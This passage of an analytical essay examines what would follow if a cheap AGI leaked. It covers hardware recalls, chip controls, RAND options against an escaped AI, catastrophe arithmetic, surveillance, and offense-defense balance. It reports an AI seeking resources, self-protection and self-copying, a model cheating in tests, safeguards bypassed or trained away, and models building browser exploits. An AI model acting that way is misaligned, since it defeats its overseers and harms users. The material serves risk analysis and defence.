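Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already know who their customers are and could report suspicious work. But no company oversees what people run on their own gaming computers, and an owner can run the model with the computer disconnected from the internet. To stop this, a government would have to put monitoring software on every private computer or search people's homes, either of which would amount to mass surveillance.

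### Controlling new chips

Governments could control chip production more easily than any other part of the hardware supply, because so few factories make high-end AI chips. Barnett adds that only a handful of suppliers provide the fast memory those chips use and the machines that print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Someone might eventually invent a simpler way to make the chips, but new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

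Governments could also require changes to chips. Barnett suggests always-on location trackers, so that a chip would work only if its location could be verified. Small buyers would rent computing power instead of owning chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting how fast chips can exchange data, which would make it harder to combine many of them into one large machine. They also discuss chips that need several parties' consent before starting a risky training run.

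Measures like these could cover gaming cards too, since the most powerful ones also come from advanced chip factories. But the measures would not affect cards that people already own, which wear out slowly. If factories stopped making gaming cards and owners lost or discarded 10 per cent of the remaining ones each year, about 35 per cent would still be in use after ten years.

### Recalling gaming cards

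Nobody keeps a register of gaming cards, so any count is rough. Nvidia reportedly sold the first 130,000 RTX 4090s in about three months. If its best gaming cards have kept selling at that rate, there are now about 2 million of them. Manufacturers ship about 35 million desktop graphics cards of all kinds each year. If each lasts six years, about 200 million are in use.

Most of those are much slower than an RTX 5090. But the RTX 3060, a mid-range card from 2021, performs a little over 10¹³ FLOP per second, the low end of Carlsmith's range for matching the brain. If that were enough, a recall would have to include most gaming cards, many laptops and the latest games consoles.

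A large government could afford to recall only the best cards, since 2 million at $2,500 each would cost $5 billion. Getting every owner to comply would be harder. If owners handed in 90 per cent of the cards, 200,000 would remain, and even at 99 per cent, 20,000 would. The people who kept them would include those who most wanted an AGI. The recall would also draw the attention of people who had not yet heard of the method.

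A recall would still reduce the number of AGIs. That could be worthwhile if the danger grew with the number of copies, but it could be of little use if a single copy could do unacceptable harm.

### Shutting down networks and power

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines three much more drastic options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. It assumes that an AI has escaped human control, is spreading around the world and presents an imminent, catastrophic danger.

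One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The effect on computers is also very uncertain. Equipment connected to long cables is the most vulnerable. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls would reduce it tenfold.

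Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. The pulses would also wreck power grids and communications that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Vermeer concludes that this may not be viable. It looks even less promising against AGIs on home computers, because the attackers would have to hit most inhabited land instead of a list of data centres.

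Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all the servers stopped, most attempts to find a website by name would probably fail after about a day, but software that already knew the numerical addresses could keep working.

Attacking the routing system, which decides how data travels between networks, would require control of most of the world's largest network operators, many of them outside the United States. Governments could also disconnect the physical links. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchanges and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. It would never disconnect everyone, because the internet has more than 1,000 exchanges, over 600 active or planned undersea cables,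 and many satellite and private connections.

Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain a rogue AI, and people would still have to find and remove it without the internet. A shutdown would do less to stop people running their own AGIs. If an AGI took up 100 gigabytes, the upper end of Byrnes's guess for what a brain stores, it would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. People could send copies by post, and copies already on home computers would keep working. The shutdown would also cut off systems that hospitals, banks, factories and emergency services depend on.

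The remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. One kind of program would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and another would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other two options but highly speculative. The programs might also escape control, and limits meant to prevent that could leave them too weak to defeat the AI. To remove a leaked AGI, they would have to break into millions of private computers, and they could not reach any that were offline.

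Vermeer leaves local power cuts out of the assessment, but suggests that authorities who knew their targets might prefer to cut off a data centre or a region. Cutting the power would work well against a large data centre once its backup supplies ran out. But a gaming computer uses less than a kilowatt under heavy load, so a small portable generator could keep it running. Cutting off a whole city to stop a few such computers would harm everyone else much more than the people using them.

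### Eight data-centre chips or one gaming card

How much these measures could achieve depends mainly on the hardware the AGI needs. The table compares an AGI that runs on eight data-centre chips with one that runs on a single gaming card.

| Measure | Eight data-centre chips | One gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting copies | Removes some, with no way to verify the rest | The same |
| Monitoring inference | Works in known data centres | Works in data centres but misses home computers |
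| Controlling new chips | Keeps the number of users from growing much | Takes many years to have much effect |
| Collecting existing hardware | Difficult, but could reach most chips | Leaves many thousands of cards |
| Cutting power or networks | Can stop known data centres | Misses copies on computers with their own power |

If the method needed eight data-centre chips, governments would have a difficult but familiar job. Most of these chips are in large data centres, and the manufacturers know who first bought them. Officials could inspect the main sites, stop sales to private buyers and require cloud companies to check their customers. They would miss smuggled chips, which leave few formal records, and chips in military data centres, which states may refuse to declare.

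If the world had 20 million suitable chips and governments lost track of only one in a thousand, the missing 20,000 could still run 2,500 of these systems. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so its electricity use would not reveal it. Governments could prevent most people from running AGI, but probably not every hostile state or well-funded criminal group.

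They would also need to have begun before the leak, because a company that feared losing its chips might hide some as soon as it heard about the method. Registers of who owned which chips, and trackers already built into the newer ones, would make it much easier to act quickly.

If an AGI could run on one gaming card, none of the measures could prevent widespread use. Takedown orders would discourage casual users, and controls on production might matter after a decade. Controlling data centres would limit how many AGIs one person or company could run. If each AGI needed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could run about a million of them, while someone with one gaming card could run one. Governments could therefore still restrict the largest users and any advantage that came from running an AGI on far more computing power.

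Training and running AGI might also need very different amounts of hardware. Cannell estimates that training would take about 1,000 GPUs. If these were gaming cards, a two-week run would use 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to require approval under the proposed treaty. The cards would draw about 575 kilowatts, which inspectors could look for.

A group could try to avoid them by connecting 1,000 home computers over the internet. Current training methods need very fast connections between chips, but companies and smaller groups keep publishing methods that work with slower ones. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for unusual patterns of data transfer, or having intelligence agencies search for such groups. Skilled developers might disguise the traffic. If even one group succeeded and published its weights, anyone with a suitable gaming card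 could run the AGI without training anything.

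## What changes when billions of people can run AGI

A recall that collected 99 per cent of the best gaming cards would still leave about 20,000 in private hands. Whether the world could live with 20,000 privately run AGIs, or with billions, depends on how likely each owner is to cause a catastrophe.

### The arithmetic

The chance of a catastrophe follows the same formula as the chance that somebody in a group leaks a secret. If *N* people can run AGI and each independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of at least one is:

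1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

| People able to run AGI | Yearly chance that each causes a catastrophe | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | One in a million | 2 per cent |
| 2 million | One in a million | 86 per cent |
| 200 million | One in a billion | 18 per cent |
| 8 billion | One in a billion | 99.97 per cent |
| 8 billion | One in a trillion | 0.8 per cent |

The first three rows correspond to the cards left after the recall, the best gaming cards now in use, and all desktop graphics cards. An AGI could reach billions of users only if it ran on phones or people could share it over the internet.

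If *N* people can run AGI and each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the average number of catastrophes a year is *N* × *p*. With 8 billion people and a *p* of one in a billion, that would be eight. Keeping the yearly chance of any catastrophe below 1 per cent would require a *p* under one in 800 billion. How much a recall could help depends on *p*. If *p* is one in a million, cutting the number of owners from 2 million to 20,000 lowers the yearly chance from 86 per cent to 2 per cent. If *p* is one in a thousand, the remaining 20,000 would still cause about 20 catastrophes a year.

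In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) applied the same formula to engineered diseases to see whether they could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. If *E* people are able to end civilisation and each has a yearly chance *P* of doing so, civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of ending within about 0.7/(*EP*) years.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Sotos thinks a few innovations in biotechnology could quickly raise it to 10,000. More than 1.5 million people published scientific work on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, nearly 180,000 of them at least five times. If *E* were 10,000 and *P* were one in ten million, civilisation would have a 50 per cent chance of lasting 700 years, but a 1 per cent chance of ending within the first ten. If *E* also grew by 2 per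 cent a year, the 700 years would shrink to 135.

Sotos also describes an earlier model by Cooper, with a population of 10 billion that grows by 2 per cent a year. Each person has a one in ten million chance each year of releasing a disease that kills half of humanity on average. Cooper found that extinction, defined as fewer than 4,000 survivors, took 8,000 years on average. But 10 billion people would initially release 1,000 such diseases a year, and if each disease took effect at once, the population would fall below 10 million in about a year. For most of the 8,000 years, only a few hundred thousand people would be alive, too few to release another disease very often.

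### What the arithmetic leaves out

People do not act independently. One attack can inspire others, so catastrophes would cluster, with more quiet years between them. Copies of the same AGI are even less independent than their owners. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a popular system has a hidden flaw that makes it escape its users' control. That chance is the same if 200 million people run the system, but all 200 million copies could fail in the same way.

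The chance of causing a catastrophe also varies from person to person. Sotos points out that, for a given average chance, this variation makes survival less likely. In the extreme case, one person who learns the technique in order to use it is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Uncertainty about the average has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI could not help anyone cause a catastrophe, and a 10 per cent chance that it could, with *p* equal to one in 100 million. The average value of *p* is one in a billion, as in the fourth row of the table, but the chance of a catastrophe among 8 billion people is about 10 per cent, not 99.97 per cent. A year in which billions of people used AGI without disaster would be good evidence that *p* was very low.

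Defences would lower the risk too. Sotos accounts for them by excluding from *E* anyone they would stop, but he doubts they could keep *E* at zero for long. Life may have many weak points, each needing its own protection. If there were a million and each took a year to protect, civilisation could remain vulnerable for a million years. After an attack with a new disease, doctors would also have to detect and identify it, develop and test a treatment, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and deliver them before the disease took hold.

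Nobody has measured *p*, so the formula cannot predict the risk from AGI. It is most useful for showing how good defences would have to be.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. In his example, Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could keep quiet, but other physicists would soon have the same idea, and explaining why they should stop publishing would spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would leave many dismissed physicists wondering what the danger was, and some would work it out. Governments could ban glass and confiscate batteries, but they would never find them all.

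Bostrom expects that people would then destroy many cities, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Society might survive through constant police raids and networks of informers, or it might break down until nobody could assemble a bomb. He concludes that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to produce.

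Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

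The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still leave the world vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years if the same five people could make a disease that killed billions.

A cheap AGI would spread much as nuclear weapons would if they were easy to make, but it would not itself be a weapon. It could give a small group the expertise of the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, but the group would still need plutonium to build a bomb. The danger would be greatest where knowledge is the main thing an attacker lacks. This is clearly true of hacking, which requires little equipment besides a computer. It may also be true of some biological attacks, though they require materials and laboratory work too.

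Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million of 8 billion people is 8,000. If each made one attempt a year and defences stopped 99.9 per cent, eight attempts a year would succeed. To keep the yearly chance of a success to 1 per cent, defences could let through only one attempt in 800,000.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people would lower the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. His reason is that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and the number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if it brings them below that threshold. If the possible range spans four orders of magnitude, the chance of this is log₁₀(2)/4, or about 7.5 per cent.

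### Surveillance and the risk of tyranny

Bostrom sees only one general remedy within a country for a technology this easy to misuse, which is to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone is preparing it. In his illustration, a "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

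Such a system might have trouble with AGI. Bostrom says that its success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether the police can tell them apart from innocent activity. An owner could give an AGI a harmful task in a few seconds, and a camera would show only somebody typing. The police would have a better chance of noticing later steps, such as an order for laboratory equipment. Bostrom suggests a narrower measure of this kind for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and nobody else could buy the machines that do it.

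Even very accurate surveillance would flag millions of innocent people. Suppose it identified 99 per cent of the 8,000 would-be attackers and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand. It would find 7,920 attackers and miss 80, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a would-be attacker.

The main objection is that a government able to stop any crime could also stop any opposition. People could not organise against bad rulers if every conversation reached the police, so a tyranny might become permanent. Bostrom acknowledges very serious potential downsides, but largely leaves them aside because he considers them well known. He also thinks the system might have to exist before the dangerous invention does, in which case a government would have to build it against a threat that might never appear.

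Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that repression may create the attackers that surveillance is meant to catch. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. He would rather reduce the influence of totalitarian movements and map possible technologies in advance so that researchers can see which ones to avoid.

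A character in a novel is weak evidence for the size of this effect. If surveillance doubled the number of attackers from 8,000 to 16,000 but stopped 99 per cent of them, only 160 would get through. If it stopped only 40 per cent, 9,600 would get through, and the world would be less safe than before. Ćirković's argument therefore counts most against surveillance that is oppressive and not very effective, the kind governments have the most experience building.

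Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, also responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on stronger government. Bostrom's example shows what would follow from a very dangerous invention but not how likely one is, so it does not settle that dispute.

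### Deliberate misuse and loss of control

The catastrophes described so far are deliberate, but AGI could also cause harm that its owner did not intend, by pursuing a goal that the owner described badly or one that it acquired in training. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) treats deliberate misuse and loss of control as separate dangers, and loss of control as the worse one.

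The essay argues that a leaked AGI would soon have no working safeguards, because people with a model's weights can train away its safety rules. Removing the safety rules from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees. A leaked AGI would then give criminals and hostile states the kind of expertise that the United States and its allies now get from their best scientists.

AI Frontiers compares losing control of AGI to the spread of an invasive species such as the cane toad. An AGI with a goal of its own would have reasons to acquire money and computing power, protect itself and make copies of itself. It could rent servers and hire people to work for it. The comparison describes well how such a system could spread, but it does not show that an AGI would want to. That depends on how people train it, and nobody knows what an AGI trained by a method that does not yet exist would want.

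Current models give some reason for concern. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 breaking instructions in some tests. Cheating in a test is much less serious than taking over other people's computers, but anyone can download this model, and most of the people who run it will check its behaviour less carefully than Irregular did.

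Carelessness is also far more common than a wish to destroy civilisation. Perhaps one person in a million would try to start a pandemic, but nearly everyone sometimes ignores a warning or skips a safety check. If 200 million people ran AGIs and one in a million lost control of theirs each year, 200 AGIs would escape annually. Most might do little damage, like most computer viruses, but the police could not prevent these escapes by looking for criminal intent, because the owners would have none.

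The two dangers need different remedies:

| Measure | Deliberate misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of punishment | Deters most people, but not the most determined | Encourages care, but cannot prevent honest mistakes |
| An AGI that reliably obeys its user | Makes misuse easier | Prevents most of it |
| An AGI that refuses harmful requests | Works until somebody removes the refusals | Helps only if the AGI also stays under control |
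| Protection against the harm itself, such as secure software | Helps | Helps |

An AGI that did exactly what its owner wanted would solve only part of the problem. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that developers have built obedient AGIs. It predicts that more and more people will own AGIs that can improve themselves, unless somebody uses one to stop the rest. One commenter replied that preventing others from taking over the world for the foreseeable future might be much easier than controlling the world forever. If so, obedient AGIs might leave time for a less drastic solution. A sudden leak would leave less time, because many people would have AGIs before anyone could use one to stop them.

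People could also lose control slowly, without an attack or accident. Bostrom describes a type of vulnerability in which many people each gain from a slightly damaging action, and the damage adds up to a disaster. He suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income could tempt half the population. Letting an AGI make one's decisions might work this way. A company that let its AGI choose investments and hire staff could do better than its rivals, so they would copy it. In AI Frontiers' scenario, this continues until no human institution could quickly change course. Better security or policing would not prevent this, because each step would be legal and would look sensible to the person taking it.

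### Whether good AGIs could stop bad ones

If AGI became common, most of it would presumably belong to people who did not want a catastrophe. They might use it to protect themselves and everyone else.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that well-behaved AGIs could protect us from out-of-control ones in many situations. Some kinds of attack are much easier to carry out than to defend against. People may not trust a well-behaved AGI enough to give it the power it would need, and its owners may lack the resources. In some cases, the only effective defence may be to stop anyone from building the bad AGI. Byrnes does not expect better computer security, international cooperation or a more resilient society to solve the problem.

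Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, in a passage Max Ra quoted in a comment, lists some advantages of an out-of-control AGI. It can steal, lie and start wars, and it doesn't need to get different groups of people to agree on anything. A defender's AGI that broke into other people's computers to remove a dangerous program would be committing a crime, and its owner could go to prison. But defenders can openly raise money, call the police and ask the public for help, while a criminal AGI must hide.

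Byrnes thinks the remaining options are extreme. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. Developers could build a friendly AGI that acted without permission and did not let people correct it or switch it off. Or the world could create a huge defence system after an AGI had caused a disaster. He considers all three unlikely, partly because a mistake in carrying them out could itself be disastrous.

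Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful about defence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that *AI 2027* gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to put air filters and disease sensors in buildings.

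Buterin lists several defences against an engineered disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, and he gives 10 to 20 as a rough range. He says this would stop even measles from spreading. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would be just enough and a 10-fold one would not. A designer who knew about the defences could also try to make a disease that evaded them.

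He expects computer security to favour defenders in the end. Attackers look for mistakes in programs, but a developer with an equally good AI could find them before release. He also suggests that everyone should have an AI on their own device that works for them and warns them of attempts to manipulate or deceive them.

Buterin admits that his arguments are speculative. He is also responding to a scenario in which a single AI decides whether to attack humanity, and he argues that a good chance of even partial failure would deter it. Deterrence would be much less effective against thousands of separate attackers, some of whom would not mind failing. A leaked, cheap AGI would meet one of his conditions, since no single owner would be far ahead in technology, but it would also create many more attackers than he had in mind.

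Byrnes and Buterin disagree partly about how quickly defenders could act. An AGI could write safer software within days, and companies could send it to millions of computers almost at once. Electricians have to install air filters one building at a time, and a better filter design would not increase the number of electricians. If AGI spread in weeks, defenders would have the safer software long before the filters were installed.

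In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied the related question of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find the same share of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

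| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 10 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 1 per cent |

When attacker and defender are both poor at finding software flaws, the attacker usually has none to exploit. As both improve, the attacker succeeds almost every time, until both are so good that hardly any flaws remain. Buterin's prediction about the end of this process could therefore be right even if the years before it were terrible. The example does not apply well to biology, because nobody can rewrite the human body as easily as a program.

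### A test on Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's researchers got GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox using security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers imitated an unsophisticated hacker who had only the information available on the day of each release. They tested the six versions that came out between 17 September and 26 October, and all six attacks worked.

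A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The whole project cost much more than the $1,000 of computing used in each attack. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, which failed. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied partly on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder.

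No company hosting the model refused or stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but say they otherwise behaved just as a real attacker would.

A closed model had passed a similar test some months earlier. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and eight more from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Anthropic could limit who used Mythos, but nobody can limit who uses GLM-5.3, so within months this ability went from a few dozen selected companies to anyone with $1,000.

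Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week. If an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an attack and users wait a week for the fix, users are exposed for five days. Ament and colleagues recommend shortening the delay and keeping fixes private until they are ready to send out. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall, and six successes against one browser and none against another are too little evidence to settle that. The test does show that a defender who finds and fixes a flaw can still help an attacker if the fix reaches users too slowly.

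### Time to prepare

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments should use the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. She thinks this is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to permanently stop the ability from spreading.

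Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that because large developers usually find a dangerous ability first, they can warn governments and use their stronger models to build defences. For example, developers could search important software for flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues make an exception for fields such as biotechnology, where attackers may have such an advantage that even a better model cannot protect people. They want governments to have ways of restricting dangerous abilities in these fields ready before those abilities begin to spread.

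Anthropic tested this idea in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Even the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them severe, which Anthropic says is almost a fifth of all the severe Firefox vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025.

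The head start lasted about five months. In August Z.AI announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two more weeks while it strengthened the safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI gave selected security companies early access in the meantime. Fasano and colleagues got past the controls between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Ament and colleagues also met no resistance from the model.

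The trial was a partial success. Defenders used their head start to remove many old flaws that GLM-5.3 could otherwise have found, but the model still broke into six Firefox releases that came out afterwards. The head start did little about flaws they had not yet found or fixes they had not yet written. Defenders will have to keep working at this pace as long as attackers have good models.

Open-weight models' current lag in hacking ability suggests a head start of about five months. A sudden leak of a cheap AGI could reduce it to the few weeks Byrnes allows for a training run, or to nothing if the weights got out. At its April rate, Mozilla would have fixed only about 200 bugs in two weeks. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and that was exceptionally fast.

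The leak would also remove the warning that Toner and Pilz and colleagues count on. When a large company finds a dangerous ability, governments know whom to ask. Five people with a few gaming graphics cards have no legal department or habit of reporting to officials, and they may not know that their system can design a disease, so governments might first learn of the ability when somebody uses it.

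People would therefore have to start preparing for a sudden leak without knowing exactly what was coming. Some measures would be worth a government's money even if nobody ever found a cheap way to build AGI. Faster software updates protect people from ordinary criminals, and cleaner air in public buildings reduces influenza as well as engineered diseases. Defences that work only against one imagined attack are harder to justify in advance.

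Defenders would at least get the leaked AGI at the same time as everyone else. They could use it to find flaws, design vaccines and plan the response much faster than people do now. But it would speed up manufacturing much less than research, and it wouldn't help defenders who were still waiting for permission to use it.

### The case for wide access

Some developers have said they want everyone to have AGI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in early 2024 that Meta would build it and make it open source, and AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek representatives announced a similar intention a year later. Ordinary people would gain a great deal. Anyone with a suitable computer could have the help of a good doctor, lawyer, engineer and teacher, including people who have never been able to afford one.

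The strongest political argument for wide access is that AGI in only a few hands is dangerous too. Buterin argues that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. If a single government or company had AGI and meant harm, or if its AGI escaped control, nobody else would have the means to resist. He therefore wants the technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. He still favours slowing down the most advanced AI, and does not conclude that openness is enough to make faster progress good.

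The formula at the start of this section also applies when only a few organisations have AGI. Suppose there were five, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of using it to seize power. The chance that at least one did so would be about 5 per cent in a year and 39 per cent in ten years. The yearly figure is higher than the 2 per cent for 20,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each. Having fewer owners is safer only if each is trustworthy enough, and an organisation that could realistically rule the world is much more tempted than somebody with one gaming card.

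Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", meaning that people should make themselves harder to harm instead of relying on one authority to find every attacker. He adds that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against the people it was supposed to protect. Many separate defences are harder to capture, though some of them will be badly run.

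Wide access also means more people look for problems. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise Z.AI for releasing GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards, accept that the model can help defenders secure their systems. A small software company that Anthropic would not have chosen as a partner can download it and check its own code. But AI Frontiers argues that the United States and its allies already have excellent scientists, so their enemies would gain more from AGI than they would. This is a reasonable point about governments, but it overlooks hospitals, small countries and most businesses, which don't have such experts.

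Even with wide access to AGI, some people would have much more power than others, because the owner of a large data centre could run far more AGIs than the owner of a gaming graphics card. A million AGIs working together could probably outdo a single one at almost anything, so the largest companies and governments would keep much of their advantage. Wide access would give everyone else some protection and independent advice, but it would also give every would-be attacker an AGI, and one may be enough for some attacks.

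The better the defences against a particular harm, the stronger the case for wide access. For software, the benefit of millions of extra defenders could well outweigh the danger within a few years, if companies release fixes quickly. For engineered diseases, one successful attacker could do more damage than millions of careful users could repair, at least until buildings have clean air and vaccines arrive much faster.

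After a leak, a government could no longer keep access to AGI narrow. Hospitals, software companies and public health agencies would obey a ban, which would leave them without AGI to defend against people who ignored it. A government that could not enforce a ban would do better to license these organizations early and make sure they had more computing power than any attacker could assemble at home.
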